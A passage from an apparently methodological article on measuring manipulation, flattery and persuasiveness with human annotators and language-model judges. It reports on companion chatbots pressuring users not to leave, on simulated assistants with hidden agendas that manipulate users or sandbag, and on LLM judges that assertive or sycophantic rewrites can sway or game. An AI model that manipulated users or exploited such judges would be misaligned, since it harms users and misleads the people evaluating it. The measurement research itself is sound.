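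The category names can also mislead. "Emotional pressure to respond" covers only replies that press the user for an answer, such as "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?" "I exist solely for you" is classed as emotional neglect, and "You're leaving already?" as premature exit. Most people would probably say that "I exist solely for you" exerts emotional pressure too, so counting the replies in the "emotional pressure" category is a poor way to measure how much pressure an app puts on users.

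Categories also have no order. To find out which tactics were strongest, De Freitas and colleagues measured how people reacted. The tactics ranked differently by number of further messages than by people's stated wish to quit the app. One reason is that sending another message doesn't always mean the tactic worked. The researchers read 250 conversations in which participants had kept writing after a manipulative farewell. In 75% of them, the participant repeated that they were leaving, and 43% of participants gave a polite reply, so the message count partly measured politeness.

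They also asked people directly how manipulative the farewells were. About 190 people rated each message, and each person saw only one. All five tactics scored higher than a neutral farewell, including the "one more thing" line, which didn't make people more likely to say they would quit.

This is a good use of absolute ratings. Random assignment gives each message a similar mix of strict and lenient raters, and a large group averages out their differences. Individual ratings of the wish to quit typically varied by about 30 points on the 100-point scale, but an average of 190 ratings has a standard error of about 2 points. Collecting that many ratings per message is manageable for six messages, but 6,000 messages would need more than a million ratings.

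### Scoring manipulation from 0 to 10

In *CogManip*, Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026) had one language model play an assistant with a hidden objective and another play the user, for four turns. To measure how much manipulation the conversations contained, fourteen trained annotators scored 1,680 of them for 15 strategies, such as false urgency, emotional blackmail and encouraging dependency. They scored each strategy from 0 to 10, so a conversation's total could range from 0 to 150.

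The annotators could read the assistant's private reasoning as well as its replies. This makes intent easier to judge, but the scores then depend partly on text the user never saw.

Annotators used the scale very differently, even when they had scored the same conversations. Some gave totals ranging from 0 to 120. GPT-4o, which also scored the conversations, gave totals mostly between 20 and 40. Few of its totals were near zero, possibly because it was instructed not to give zeros lightly and to award 1 to 3 points for even a weak sign of a strategy. Ten weak signs worth 2 points each add up to 20, the same total as two strategies at full strength.

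Yue and colleagues standardized the human scores to make them comparable across annotators. They subtracted each annotator's average from that person's totals, then divided by that person's standard deviation. After the same standardization, GPT-4o's scores correlated with the human scores at 0.459.

Yue and colleagues call this strong evidence that the two are consistent and cite a very small p-value, but that only shows that the correlation isn't zero. A correlation of 0.459 means that one set of scores accounts for about 21% of the variation in the other. Noise in the human scores could be part of the reason the correlation isn't higher. If the human scores had a reliability of 0.5, even a judge that measured manipulation perfectly would correlate with them at only 0.71.

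Standardizing removes differences in how severely annotators score, but it also removes real differences between the items they scored. If one annotator scores three replies from an aggressive companion app and another scores three from a wellness app, standardizing removes the real difference between the two sets.

| | Original totals | Standardized scores |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive app | 60, 80, 100 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 |
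| Wellness app | 0, 10, 20 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 |

After standardizing, the two apps look identical, and the wellness app's worst reply, with a total of 20, scores higher than the aggressive app's middle reply, with a total of 80. Standardizing has destroyed accurate information if the two annotators were equally strict, but it may have corrected a real distortion if the first annotator was much stricter, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which happened.

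Yue and colleagues reduced this risk by giving each of seven pairs of annotators a different set of 240 conversations, with equal numbers from each of five kinds of scenario and from each of six models. The sets probably had similar average levels of manipulation, so most of the difference between annotators' averages probably came from how severely they rated.

However, the sets contained different scenarios, and no conversation appeared in more than one set. A severity model like the one for hate speech couldn't have distinguished a lenient pair of annotators from a mild set of conversations either. Giving all 14 annotators a few of the same conversations would have solved this problem.

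Even with perfectly balanced sets, standardizing changes the meaning of a score of 0 from "the annotator found no manipulation" to "the conversation was average for that annotator." If all six models became twice as manipulative and the annotators doubled their scores, the standardized scores wouldn't change.

A single total also gives a point for one strategy the same weight as a point for any other. Yue and colleagues correlated strategy scores with how well the simulated user resisted, using averages for each model in each kind of scenario. The correlation with resistance was −0.81 for emotional blackmail, −0.14 for tactical deception and +0.34 for "strategic sandbagging", which means hiding an agenda behind a show of neutrality.

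That suggests the strategies shouldn't count equally, but it doesn't establish the right weights. Because GPT-4o simulated the user and scored both the strategies and the user's resistance, the correlations could partly reflect GPT-4o's assumptions about how emotional blackmail affects people.

### Comparing persuasive texts

Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2024), in *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language*, used comparisons instead. They had language models rewrite short texts from news articles, debates and chats to sound more or less persuasive. Three crowd workers then judged each of 2,697 pairs of an original and its rewrite. The workers chose the text with more persuasive language and said whether it had marginally, moderately or heavily more, which gave a score between −3 and 3 with no neutral option.

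Krippendorff's alpha was 0.61 after quality control. The researchers redid annotations when a worker failed too many check questions or when two workers' answers to a batch had a kappa of 0.2 or less. This affected 15.9% of the annotations and probably raised alpha.

Pauli and colleagues averaged the three scores for each pair, and they note that an average near zero is ambiguous. Scores of −1, 1 and 1 average 0.33, and so do scores of −3, 2 and 2. The first set means that everyone thinks the texts are nearly equal, while the second means that people see a clear difference but disagree about its direction. A dataset should keep the individual scores because they distinguish these cases.

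The scale also mixes the size of the difference with the worker's confidence. Workers were supposed to choose "marginally more" if they could barely decide, and "heavily more" if the difference was large and they could clearly explain it. But a worker can be certain that one text is only slightly more persuasive. In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026), crowd workers read two debates on the same topic, chose the one in which Speaker A had argued more persuasively, and rated their confidence separately. Speaker A took the same side in both debates, which helped prevent workers' own opinions from favoring either one.

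Pauli and colleagues' comparisons can't put all the texts on one scale, because they pair each original only with its own rewrite. The dataset consists of thousands of unlinked pairs. It can show that a rewrite of a charity appeal is more persuasive than the original, but not whether the appeal is more persuasive than a campaign speech.

This wasn't a serious problem because they wanted to measure how much language models change a text's persuasiveness. They trained a model to predict the scores and applied it to new rewrites. Language models asked simply to paraphrase usually produced texts less persuasive than the originals. When they told one model to act as a tabloid journalist, its paraphrases tended to be more persuasive. Neither finding requires a scale shared by unrelated texts.

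Pauli and colleagues argue that choosing the more persuasive of two texts is much easier than agreeing on an absolute scale. This is plausible, but they collected no absolute ratings to test it. Agreement also varied within their pairwise comparisons. Workers agreed more when a model had tried to make a text less persuasive than when it had tried to make one more persuasive, possibly because attempts to reduce persuasiveness produced larger differences.

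### Best-worst scaling for offensive comments

Offensiveness, like manipulation, is a matter of judgment, and one dataset shows how comparisons can place thousands of comments on a common scale. Hada, Sudhir and colleagues (2021), in *Ruddit*, scored 6,000 Reddit comments with best-worst scaling. Each comment appeared in eight sets of four, and six people judged each set, so every comment received 48 judgments. The scores run from −1 for the most supportive comments to 1 for the most offensive. Random sets linked comments from different forums, so they could be scored together.

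Hada and colleagues chose comparisons partly because annotators can become desensitized. After reading several vicious comments, someone might no longer call a moderately rude one offensive, but could still tell that it was ruder than a polite one. Comparisons would be just as useful for labeling manipulation, since an annotator who has read a hundred desperate pleas may stop noticing a mild guilt trip. Hada and colleagues didn't measure how much comparisons helped.

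Hada and colleagues reported a split-half reliability of 0.88 rather than a kappa, because they consider standard agreement measures unsuitable for comparisons. When two comments are about equally offensive, annotators should disagree, and their disagreement correctly gives the comments similar scores. Both halves used the same sets of four comments, so the 0.88 may be too high, for the same reason as with the English words and phrases.

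### How much praise, and how much is too much

*Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) used pairwise comparisons and absolute ratings, on different items, to study when a chatbot praises people too much. That depends on more than the strength of the praise. "Great job" may be right for a five-year-old who solves a simple sum, but it would sound odd to an engineer who did the same.

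They therefore measured the strength of praise separately from whether it was excessive. For strength, two of the researchers labeled 1,909 sentences and used best-worst scaling to judge their intensity. Weighted kappa, which penalizes near misses less than large disagreements, was 0.750. For excess, two team members read 1,000 complete responses, each with a description of the user and the user's message, and labeled the praise as warranted or excessive. Kappa was 0.742.

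Vennemeyer and colleagues then combined the two ideas in a formula:

$$\text{excess praise} = \max(0,\; P - W)$$

Here $P$ is the amount of praise in the response and $W$ is the amount the situation warrants. The researchers calculated the excess separately for praise of the person, their effort and their work, then combined the results. $W$ rises when the user does better than expected for someone of their background. A language model measured the praise in each response, and the researchers used some of their own "warranted" and "excessive" labels to estimate how $W$ should vary.

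They tested the formula on responses they had held back. In random pairs of one excessive and one acceptable response, the amount of praise alone ranked the excessive one higher 85% of the time. Subtracting the warranted praise raised this to 92%. The amount of praise predicted the label well, but it couldn't account for the same words being fine for one user and excessive for another.

The researchers also checked whether outsiders shared their idea of excess. They asked two educators, each with more than 30 years of classroom experience, to label responses using only a definition of praise. The educators agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.581 and with the researchers at an average kappa of 0.454. The formula also did worse against the educators' labels, ranking the excessive response higher 84% of the time.

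The yes/no labels don't show what the two groups disagreed about. The educators may have disagreed about which responses were most flattering, or they may have ranked them in the same order but set a different threshold. Pairwise comparisons could help distinguish these explanations. If both groups consistently picked the same response as more excessive, most of the disagreement would be about the threshold.

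### Why the format can't take the credit

Agreement can differ as much within one format as it does between best-worst scaling (0.750) and yes/no questions about AI agents (0.27), so those two figures don't show that comparisons work better. The last row of this table comes from *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), in which two of the researchers sorted statements by type and by persuasion strategy.

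| What changed | Higher kappa | Lower kappa |
|---|---|---|
| The annotators | 0.742 (two researchers judging excessive praise) | 0.454 (researchers and educators) |
| The texts | 0.836 (all responses checked for deception) | 0.554 (responses about education) |
| The question | 0.660 (persuasion strategy) | 0.450 (type of statement) |

The projects differ in all these ways at once. The researchers who judged praise had designed the task themselves, while the crowd workers who judged AI agents read long conversations about subjects like privacy law and code review. Giving the crowd workers a different format wouldn't have removed those differences.

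Some of the figures measure different things. The reliability of 0.88 for offensive comments comes from splitting the judgments of each comment into two halves of 24 and comparing the averages. By the standard formula for averaged judgments, single judgments would need to correlate at only 0.23 to produce that figure.

The praise study avoids some of these problems because members of a single research team used both formats. Their agreement was nearly the same, at 0.750 when they compared the strength of single sentences and 0.742 when they gave absolute labels for the appropriateness of whole responses. This doesn't show that the formats are equally good, because the tasks differed and only the first figure gives partial credit for near misses. Appropriateness may be harder to judge, in which case the similar agreement would favor absolute labels.

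## Experiments with language-model judges

There is good reason to doubt that the results with human annotators apply to language models. Comparisons help people partly because they cancel differences in how severely each annotator rates. If one model scores every item, it applies the same severity to all of them, so there are no such differences to cancel. A model also doesn't tire or become desensitized over many items if each prompt starts a new conversation. But models have their own habits when giving numerical scores, and the order of two texts in a prompt can change their answer.

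### Emotion in tweets

In an early test, Bagdon, Karmalker and colleagues (*You are an expert annotator*, 2024) had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 judge the intensity of emotion in about 7,100 tweets. The tweets came from Mohammad and Bravo-Marquez's best-worst scaling project on anger, fear, joy and sadness.

| Format given to GPT-3.5 | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|
| Rating one tweet per prompt | 0.62 |
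| Rating four tweets per prompt | 0.66 |
| Pairwise comparison | 0.77 |
| Best-worst scaling | 0.78 |

The pairwise figure comes from only 200 tweets per emotion, since comparing every tweet with every other would have cost too much. The two rating figures are for the best of six versions of the scale. With one tweet per prompt, the correlation was about 0.14 on a decimal scale from 0 to 1. It rose to 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 10, and to 0.62 when the prompt also described the points on that scale.

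*LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, a 2026 paper, cites a similar gap for the same generation of model. It reports that when ChatGPT-3.5 judged the difficulty of test questions, its comparisons correlated with the true difficulty at 0.404 and its direct ratings at 0.183.

Best-worst scaling had an unfair advantage with the tweets, because GPT-3.5 judged the same sets of four as the human annotators, so luck in the grouping affected both the model's scores and the humans'. When Bagdon and colleagues tried new random sets, the correlation was 0.76 with 50% more sets, and it took three times as many to get back to 0.78. Sharing the sets therefore helped a little, but not enough to explain the lead over ratings.

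The format of the human labels may matter more. Bagdon and colleagues repeated the test on 1,250 news headlines that people had rated from 0 to 100 for six emotions. With a separate prompt for each emotion, best-worst scaling and rating headlines four at a time each did better on three emotions. When each prompt covered all six emotions, as in the human task, ratings did better on five. People gave most headlines low ratings, and so did GPT-3.5, whereas its best-worst scores were spread around the middle. A format can therefore look better just because it matches the one used for the human labels.

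Changing the format may not fix GPT-3.5's weakness with implied emotion. Bagdon and colleagues read the 40 tweets where its best-worst scores differed most from people's. Twenty-one named the emotion, and GPT-3.5 usually scored those higher than people had. The other 19 only implied the emotion or didn't express it, and GPT-3.5 scored 13 of them lower than people had. A similar model might miss a guilt trip like "I'll just sit here by myself, then", which doesn't name guilt or loneliness.

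### Scores that bunch on a few numbers

*Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (Licht, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) reports a broader test on three sets of political texts. The reference scores came from a Bradley-Terry model fitted to people's earlier pairwise comparisons of the texts.

| Texts | Construct | Number of texts | Human comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey answers about immigration | Fear or worry | 334 | 6,489 |
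| US Senate campaign ads | Negativity toward opponents | 935 | 9,489 |
| Statements in congressional hearings | Grandstanding, or making political points instead of seeking information | 3,499 | 38,348 |

The first two sets come from Carlson and Montgomery's work. The judges were two of Meta's Llama models (Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B) and three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 (7B, 32B and 72B). The number before the B is the model's size in billions of parameters.

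When Licht and colleagues asked models for a score from 1 to 9, the models used only part of the scale. Llama 3.3 70B gave most of the ads either a 1 or an 8. Other models used other numbers most often, and agreement between models was moderate at best, even within the same family.

One possible cause of bunching in models' ratings is that some numbers are much more common than others in their training text. In one large training dataset, "25 percent" appears about 5 million times, compared with about 1 million for "24 percent" or "26 percent". Bunching is especially likely on a scale from 0 to 100, where models often choose multiples of 5 or 10.

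The choice of scale can also change the results. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) tested different rating scales for political leaning, toxicity and sentiment. Toxicity scores were the most sensitive to the scale, particularly to whether it included negative numbers. More reasoning effort made open models' scores less sensitive. Two teams that prompt the same model to rate manipulativeness could therefore get different results just because one used 0 to 10 and the other used −5 to 5.

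Bunching makes it harder to interpret a gap between a model's scores and people's. *LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation* (2026) used a model to read what people wrote about an experience and predict how they rated it on a scale from 0 to 10. If the model's score is less extreme than the person's, the person may have emphasized different things in the text and the rating, or the model may have avoided the end of the scale. The study couldn't fully separate these explanations.

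### Averaging over the model's probabilities

A language model doesn't produce a score directly. It assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word, number or piece of a word), and the software then picks one. The usual score keeps only the winner, but researchers can use all the probabilities to calculate an average:

$$s = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{9} k\,P(k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{9} P(k)}$$

Here $P(k)$ is the probability that the model's next token is the number $k$. The denominator corrects for any probability the model gives to tokens that aren't scores.

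Suppose a model rates farewells B and C for emotional pressure.

| | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Most likely score | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farewell B | 10% | 70% | 20% | 0% | 6 | 6.1 |
| Farewell C | 0% | 60% | 30% | 10% | 6 | 6.5 |

The plain scores are tied, but the weighted scores put C higher because they reflect a slight lean in the model's output that the plain scores don't show.

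Licht and colleagues found that comparisons gave better measurements than plain scores, and that weighted scores ranked texts at least as well as comparisons did. These are the results for Qwen 2.5 72B, with five labeled examples in each prompt. The error is the root mean squared difference from the reference scores, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Construct | Rank correlation, comparisons | Rank correlation, weighted scores | Error, comparisons | Error, weighted scores |
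|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration fear | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Ad negativity | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Grandstanding | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.19 | 0.29 |

The weighted scores matched the order of the reference scores more closely than the model's comparison scores did for all three constructs, even though the reference scores came from human comparisons. But the comparison scores had smaller errors for two of the three, perhaps partly because they and the reference scores both came from a Bradley-Terry fit, which would tend to spread texts along the scale in a similar way.

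Weighted scores also need far fewer prompts. Scoring 935 ads takes 935 prompts, while comparing the 9,489 pairs would take about 38,000, because Licht and colleagues asked about each pair four times, with the texts in both orders and the labels "1" and "2" both ways round. This precaution mattered because the labels could affect the answer. In one of their examples, the model gave the first text a 99.6% chance of winning, but only 30% when they swapped only the labels. The average over all four versions was 69%.

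The weighted average helps less when a model puts nearly all its probability on one score. If it gives 99% to a 6 and 1% to a 7, the weighted score is 6.01. In these tests, Llama 3.3 70B concentrated its probability on one score much more than the smaller Llama did, so its weighted scores stayed bunched.

The method also requires access to the probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide in full. OpenAI's GPT-4o returns only the 20 most likely tokens, and for more than 90% of texts at least one of the nine scores was missing. Its results on the ads were still similar to those of the open models. Newer models that reason before answering may pose another problem, since Licht and colleagues cite evidence that written reasoning can concentrate the probability on one answer. Averaging the answers to a question asked many times estimates the same quantity without access to the probabilities,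 but it can't recover differences lost through that concentration.

### The right order with the wrong distances

Two models can rank texts almost equally well but differ greatly in how accurately they score them. On the campaign ads, with no examples in the prompt, Llama 3.3 70B's weighted scores had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the reference scores, and Qwen 2.5 72B's had 0.91. But Llama's typical error was 0.29, more than twice Qwen's 0.13. Even with five examples in the prompt, Llama's scores bunched around 0, 0.9 and 1.

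Rank correlation is unaffected by this because it depends only on the order. Suppose five replies are evenly spaced in emotional pressure, and a model scores them like this.

| | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Reply 4 | Reply 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True intensity | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Model's score | 0 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1 |

The rank correlation is a perfect 1, but the model scores a mild reply close to the most extreme one. This error matters when someone averages the scores. If one app produces replies 1 and 5, its true average is 0.5. If another produces replies 2 and 3, its true average is 0.375, so the second app is less pressuring. The model's scores average 0.5 for the first app and 0.89 for the second, which reverses the order.

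A team can tolerate this if it only wants to find the most manipulative conversations for human review, but not if it wants to measure how much manipulation fell after retraining a chatbot.

Some of the model's apparent errors may come from the human scores. Licht and colleagues selected 60 pairs of survey answers about immigration that Qwen 2.5 72B's scores and the human reference scores ranked in opposite order, choosing pairs with especially large disagreements. Four annotators compared the answers in each pair without knowing which answer each method had scored higher. A majority sided with the model on 41 pairs and with the reference scores on one, and the other 18 had no clear winner. Two of the annotators were members of the research team, and agreement among the four was modest (alpha 0.413), but the 41-to-1 result is lopsided enough to suggest that some answers had misleading reference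 scores despite appearing in nearly 40 comparisons each.

Qwen also agreed with people about as well as people's ratings and comparisons agreed with each other. For the ads, experts' direct ratings had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the scores from crowd workers' comparisons. Qwen's weighted scores had a correlation of 0.91 with the comparison scores and 0.90 with the experts' ratings.

### Training a small model on comparisons

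Human comparisons can also train a small model to give scores. Licht and colleagues used the same method that developers use for reward models. The small model gives each text a score $r$, and training reduces the following loss for each pair in which people picked C over B:

$$\ell = -\log\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_C - r_B)}}$$

The fraction is the Bradley-Terry probability that C wins. The model calculates each text's score from its words, whereas an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit estimates a separate number for each text. The trained model can therefore score a new text without any comparisons.

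DeBERTa-v3-large, an older model with roughly a hundredth as many parameters as the largest prompted ones, learned well from about 1,000 pairs.

| Rank correlation with reference scores | Immigration fear | Ad negativity | Grandstanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, 500 pairs | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| DeBERTa, 1,000 pairs | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| DeBERTa, 2,000 pairs | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| Best prompted model, weighted scores | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.66 |

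Training the same model to predict the Bradley-Terry scores directly took more data. This may be because a text's score is unreliable when it has few comparisons, and direct training treats the score as exact.

The small model had an advantage because it learned from the same group of annotators who supplied the reference scores. It could learn how they understood grandstanding, the construct on which it beat the prompted models most clearly. But if annotators mistake sadness for emotional pressure, a model trained on 1,000 of their comparisons will probably do the same.

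### Distraction by irrelevant features

Tripathi and colleagues tested whether language-model judges are more easily distracted when they rate responses or when they compare them. The judges were Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 3B and Qwen 2.5 72B. For each pair of chatbot responses, the researchers recorded which one the judge preferred. Another model then rewrote the losing response to make it more assertive, wordier or more sycophantic, with instructions not to change any facts or correct any errors, and the judge evaluated the pair again.

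| Feature added to the losing response | Preference flipped, comparisons | Preference flipped, ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Assertiveness | 35.5% | 9.0% |
| Wordiness | 35.2% | 9.3% |
| Sycophancy | 34.9% | 9.7% |

Larger models weren't reliably better judges. Assertiveness flipped 42.5% of Llama 3.3 70B's comparisons, the most for any judge and feature, and 25.5% of Qwen 2.5 72B's, the fewest.

Some flips may have been reasonable, because the questions were open-ended and a confident or polite version could be a better answer even with the same facts. The test also had no neutral rewrite as a control. If a plain paraphrase flipped 15% of comparisons, for instance, the added feature would account for only part of the 35%.

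A second experiment avoided the first problem by asking only about formatting. Each of 400 prompts included three formatting instructions, such as a required number of paragraphs, and software checked whether the responses followed them. When both responses followed all three, a judge should have rated them equal. The four judges gave equal scores in 85% to 93% of these cases, but when asked to compare the two responses, they declared a tie in only 2% to 7%, although the prompt offered that option.

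This weakness is easy to exploit. When Tripathi and colleagues increased the assertiveness of answers from the three lowest-ranked chatbots on a leaderboard, the chatbots rose sharply in a ranking based on comparisons, but less in one based on scores. A developer who trains a chatbot to avoid being labeled manipulative could run into the same problem, since the chatbot might learn a style that earns better labels from the judge but remain manipulative.

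Comparisons with more than two options can be unstable too. Tripathi and colleagues had Llama 3 models rank sets of three responses, then replaced one response and checked whether the other two kept their order. The 70B model reversed that order 7.1% of the time when the replaced response came last and 13.5% when it came first. This violates Luce's axiom, which the Plackett-Luce model assumes, although some reversals could be ordinary inconsistency.

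### Whether ratings resist distraction or hide it

Scores on a seven-point scale may flip less often just because they are coarse. Suppose a judge's impression of emotional pressure is 4.1 for reply B and 4.3 for reply C, and making B wordier raises its figure to 4.4. A comparison then switches from C to B. If the judge must give whole numbers, both replies get a 4 before and after the change. Wordiness biases the judge equally in both formats, but it changes only the result of the comparison.

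The bias also remains in the ratings. Over many replies, an extra 0.3 would raise about three in ten scores to the next whole number, so wordy replies would still score about 0.3 too high on average.

Tripathi and colleagues calculated scores as weighted averages, which should be less coarse and are rarely identical. The high share of equal scores therefore suggests that they rounded the scores before counting ties.

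The equal scores for well-formatted responses are inconclusive. Those responses had all followed every instruction, so a judge could give each the maximum of 7 without having to detect small differences.

Another of their tests gives better evidence that ratings resist distraction. One response followed all three formatting instructions, while the other broke one, two or three of them and sounded more assertive. In comparisons, the two larger judges often picked the assertive response, especially when it had broken only one or two instructions. The scores these judges gave stayed about as accurate as they had been without the added assertiveness, so they were fine-grained enough to reflect the difference in how well the responses followed the instructions.

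But a broken formatting rule is much easier to identify than a slightly stronger guilt trip. When judging qualities like manipulativeness, which software can't check, a model that gives absolute ratings could resist distraction but also miss small differences.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) uses the term "pairwise–pointwise gap" for cases where a model confidently picks one of two responses although its average scores for them are nearly equal. A project can investigate such cases by swapping the order of the responses, rewording both in the same style, and having people compare them. If the model keeps picking the same response and people agree, there is a real difference that the scores didn't reflect. If the model's choice changes with the order or the style, the choice was based on those features and not on a real difference in the quality being judged.

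### When flattery is the construct

Flattery was a distraction in these experiments, but it is what someone labeling flattery wants to measure. The sensitivity of comparisons then becomes an advantage, because the judge should notice a slightly more flattering tone. The 35% flip rate is weak evidence about how well comparisons would measure flattery, because the judges were not asked which response was more flattering.

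The rewritten responses may not have been especially flattering. The instructions for adding "sycophancy" were to use an exceptionally polite, accommodating and supportive tone. They didn't include exaggerating praise or agreeing with the user's mistakes.

Other features, such as length, would still distract the judge. A long reply might look more flattering than a short one just because it contains more pleasant words. To test this, researchers could lengthen one reply without adding praise and see whether the judge's answer to "Which is more flattering?" changes.

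Flattery could also distort labels for other qualities. "You're the kindest person I've ever talked to, so I know you won't leave me" uses praise to apply pressure. A judge that favors the warm tone might rate a blunter reply as more manipulative. When the quality being labeled is excessive praise, a comparison might draw the judge's attention to the more gushing reply, even when the user who received it had earned the praise.

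### Consistent answers with modest accuracy

Ocampo and colleagues had 12 open models compare arguments for logic, persuasiveness and helpfulness in resolving a disagreement. The models came from five families and had 7 to 104 billion parameters. The study shows that comparisons alone don't guarantee good labels, but it can't show whether comparisons or ratings work better, because it didn't collect ratings.

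The best model was a 70-billion-parameter Llama with three examples in the prompt. Scores from its comparisons had a rank correlation of 0.477 with scores from human comparisons. Its individual answers matched the human ones 53% of the time, with a reported Cohen's kappa of 0.493.

That kappa overstates the agreement. Always giving the same answer should produce a kappa of 0, but it scored about 0.43 on the study's version of the statistic, and random answers scored 0.286. The usual calculation would probably give a kappa of around 0.2 for 53% agreement. The rank correlation is better evidence that the model detected something real, since random answers had a correlation of about zero. Only one person judged each pair, so noise in the human answers also limited how closely any model could match them.

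The models were much more consistent than accurate. Across three runs, they changed their answers on fewer than 7.75% of pairs. For example, a 22-billion-parameter Mistral model tended to pick whichever argument came second. It matched people's answers 42% to 43% of the time because people had also picked the second argument in about 40% of pairs, but the rank correlation between its scores and the human scores was slightly below zero.

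### Models released in 2026

Models have improved a lot since these tests, and the gap between formats may have narrowed. *Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications*, a September 2026 paper, tests both formats directly with GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The models either scored each record from 1 to 7 or compared records in pairs. The 4,897 records had human ratings, and each prompt included a screenshot and a profile of the person.

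In 11 of 12 results, comparisons ranked pairs of records correctly slightly more often than direct scores did. For GPT-5.4, the lead was between 1.2 and 4.0 percentage points. The human labels were ratings, so comparisons didn't benefit from matching their format. However, ties on a seven-point scale could account for part of the difference, and weighted scores might have eliminated it.

*RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models as judges, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. In each comparison, a judge saw two conversations about the same document, one with a planted flaw such as an evasive or made-up answer. For a sample of 100 pairs, the judges also scored each conversation separately from 1 to 10.

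Models that did well at comparing conversations usually also did well at scoring them, with a correlation of 0.809 between the two formats. This correlation doesn't measure whether the formats ranked the conversations themselves in the same order. The strongest judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored sound conversations more than 4 points higher than flawed ones on average, while the three weakest judges separated them by less than 1 point. Absolute scores may therefore be adequate from a strong judge but nearly useless from a weak one, at least when the flaws are this definite.

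A model may also judge another model's text poorly. Tang and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 ranked second among the judges on conversations it had generated itself, but seventh on those generated by Claude Opus 4.7. Opus rose from eleventh on GPT-5.5's conversations to third on its own. Projects that use synthetic conversations to test for manipulation should use different models to write and label them.

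The strongest recent evidence for comparisons comes from Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, who studied how reliably language-model judges rank AI systems. The main panel of six judges included Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Reliability with a single judge has a ceiling, however many questions the systems answer:

$$\text{ceiling} = \frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_{sj}^2}$$

Here $\sigma_s^2$ is the variance of the real differences between systems, and $\sigma_{sj}^2$ is the variance due to judges' consistent preferences for particular systems. If a judge always favors one chatbot's style, having that judge assess more conversations repeats the same bias.

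The ceiling for scores from 0 to 5 was 0.798 on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot questions, and between 0.829 and 0.929 on three other sets. The ceiling for comparisons was 0.986. But the two formats covered different sets of systems, with only 11 in the comparisons, and reliability looks higher when the systems in a sample differ more.

Better rating instructions also helped. In an analysis that included three weaker or redundant judges, using MT-Bench's own prompt, a scale from 1 to 10 and reference answers reduced the number of judges needed for a reliability of 0.8 from 18 to 3. In comparisons, a system still won 8.6 percentage points more often when its response came first. Anand showed every pair in both orders to correct for this order bias.

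Anand tested the judges' consistency by sending them the same questions again, but at first 99.8% of the repeat requests returned a stored copy of the earlier answer. A researcher who missed this would have concluded that the judges were perfectly consistent.

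## When comparisons form cycles

Suppose annotators usually pick reply X over reply Y as the more manipulative, Y over Z, and Z over X. These choices are intransitive, so no set of scores can reproduce them, since each reply would need a higher score than the next in the cycle. The Bradley-Terry model treats such cycles as chance, which is often right, but some arise because annotators are judging more than one quality.

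### Weak, moderate and strong transitivity

Annotators rarely agree completely, so statisticians define transitivity in terms of probabilities. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa, 2026) describes three such definitions. All three apply when annotators pick X over Y and Y over Z at least half the time, but they differ in how often annotators must then pick X over Z.

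| Version | How often X must beat Z | Minimum if X beats Y 70% of the time and Y beats Z 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | At least half the time | 50% |
| Moderate | At least as often as in the closer of the two pairs | 70% |
| Strong | At least as often as in the more one-sided pair | 80% |

The Bradley-Terry model implies the strong version and also predicts a specific win rate. Its odds multiply, so in this example it predicts that X beats Z about 90% of the time. A result of 82% would be almost as much evidence against the model as a result of 96%.

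Judgments can therefore violate the model without forming a cycle. If annotators picked X over Z only 60% of the time, the ranking X, Y, Z would still match the majority choice for every pair. The judgments would satisfy weak transitivity but not moderate or strong transitivity.

### How a cycle disappears from the scores

Suppose 15 annotators judge each pair, and X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each by 10–5. Each reply wins 15 of its 30 comparisons. A Bradley-Terry fit depends only on these totals, so it gives all three replies the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. It would also give equal scores to three replies that nobody could tell apart, although here two-thirds of annotators chose the same reply in each pair.

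The cycle shows up in the chi-squared test of fit described earlier, where the statistic is 5.1, above the cutoff of 3.8. But roughly 2% of triples of truly equal replies would score that high by chance, and a large dataset contains thousands of triples.

Cycles distort a ranking more when some pairs are compared more often than others. *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data* (Spearing, Tawn and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with three players, one who always chooses rock, one who always chooses paper and one who always chooses scissors. If rock meets scissors more often than the other pairs meet, the model ranks rock first, even though each player beats one opponent and loses to the other.

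The same thing happens with the three replies if 60 annotators compare X and Y and split 40–20 in favor of X, while the other two pairs stay at 10–5. The fitted scores are 0.23 for X, 0 for Z and −0.23 for Y. X now ranks above Z, even though two-thirds of the annotators who compared X and Z picked Z, and only the number of people who compared X and Y has changed.

### Counting circular triads

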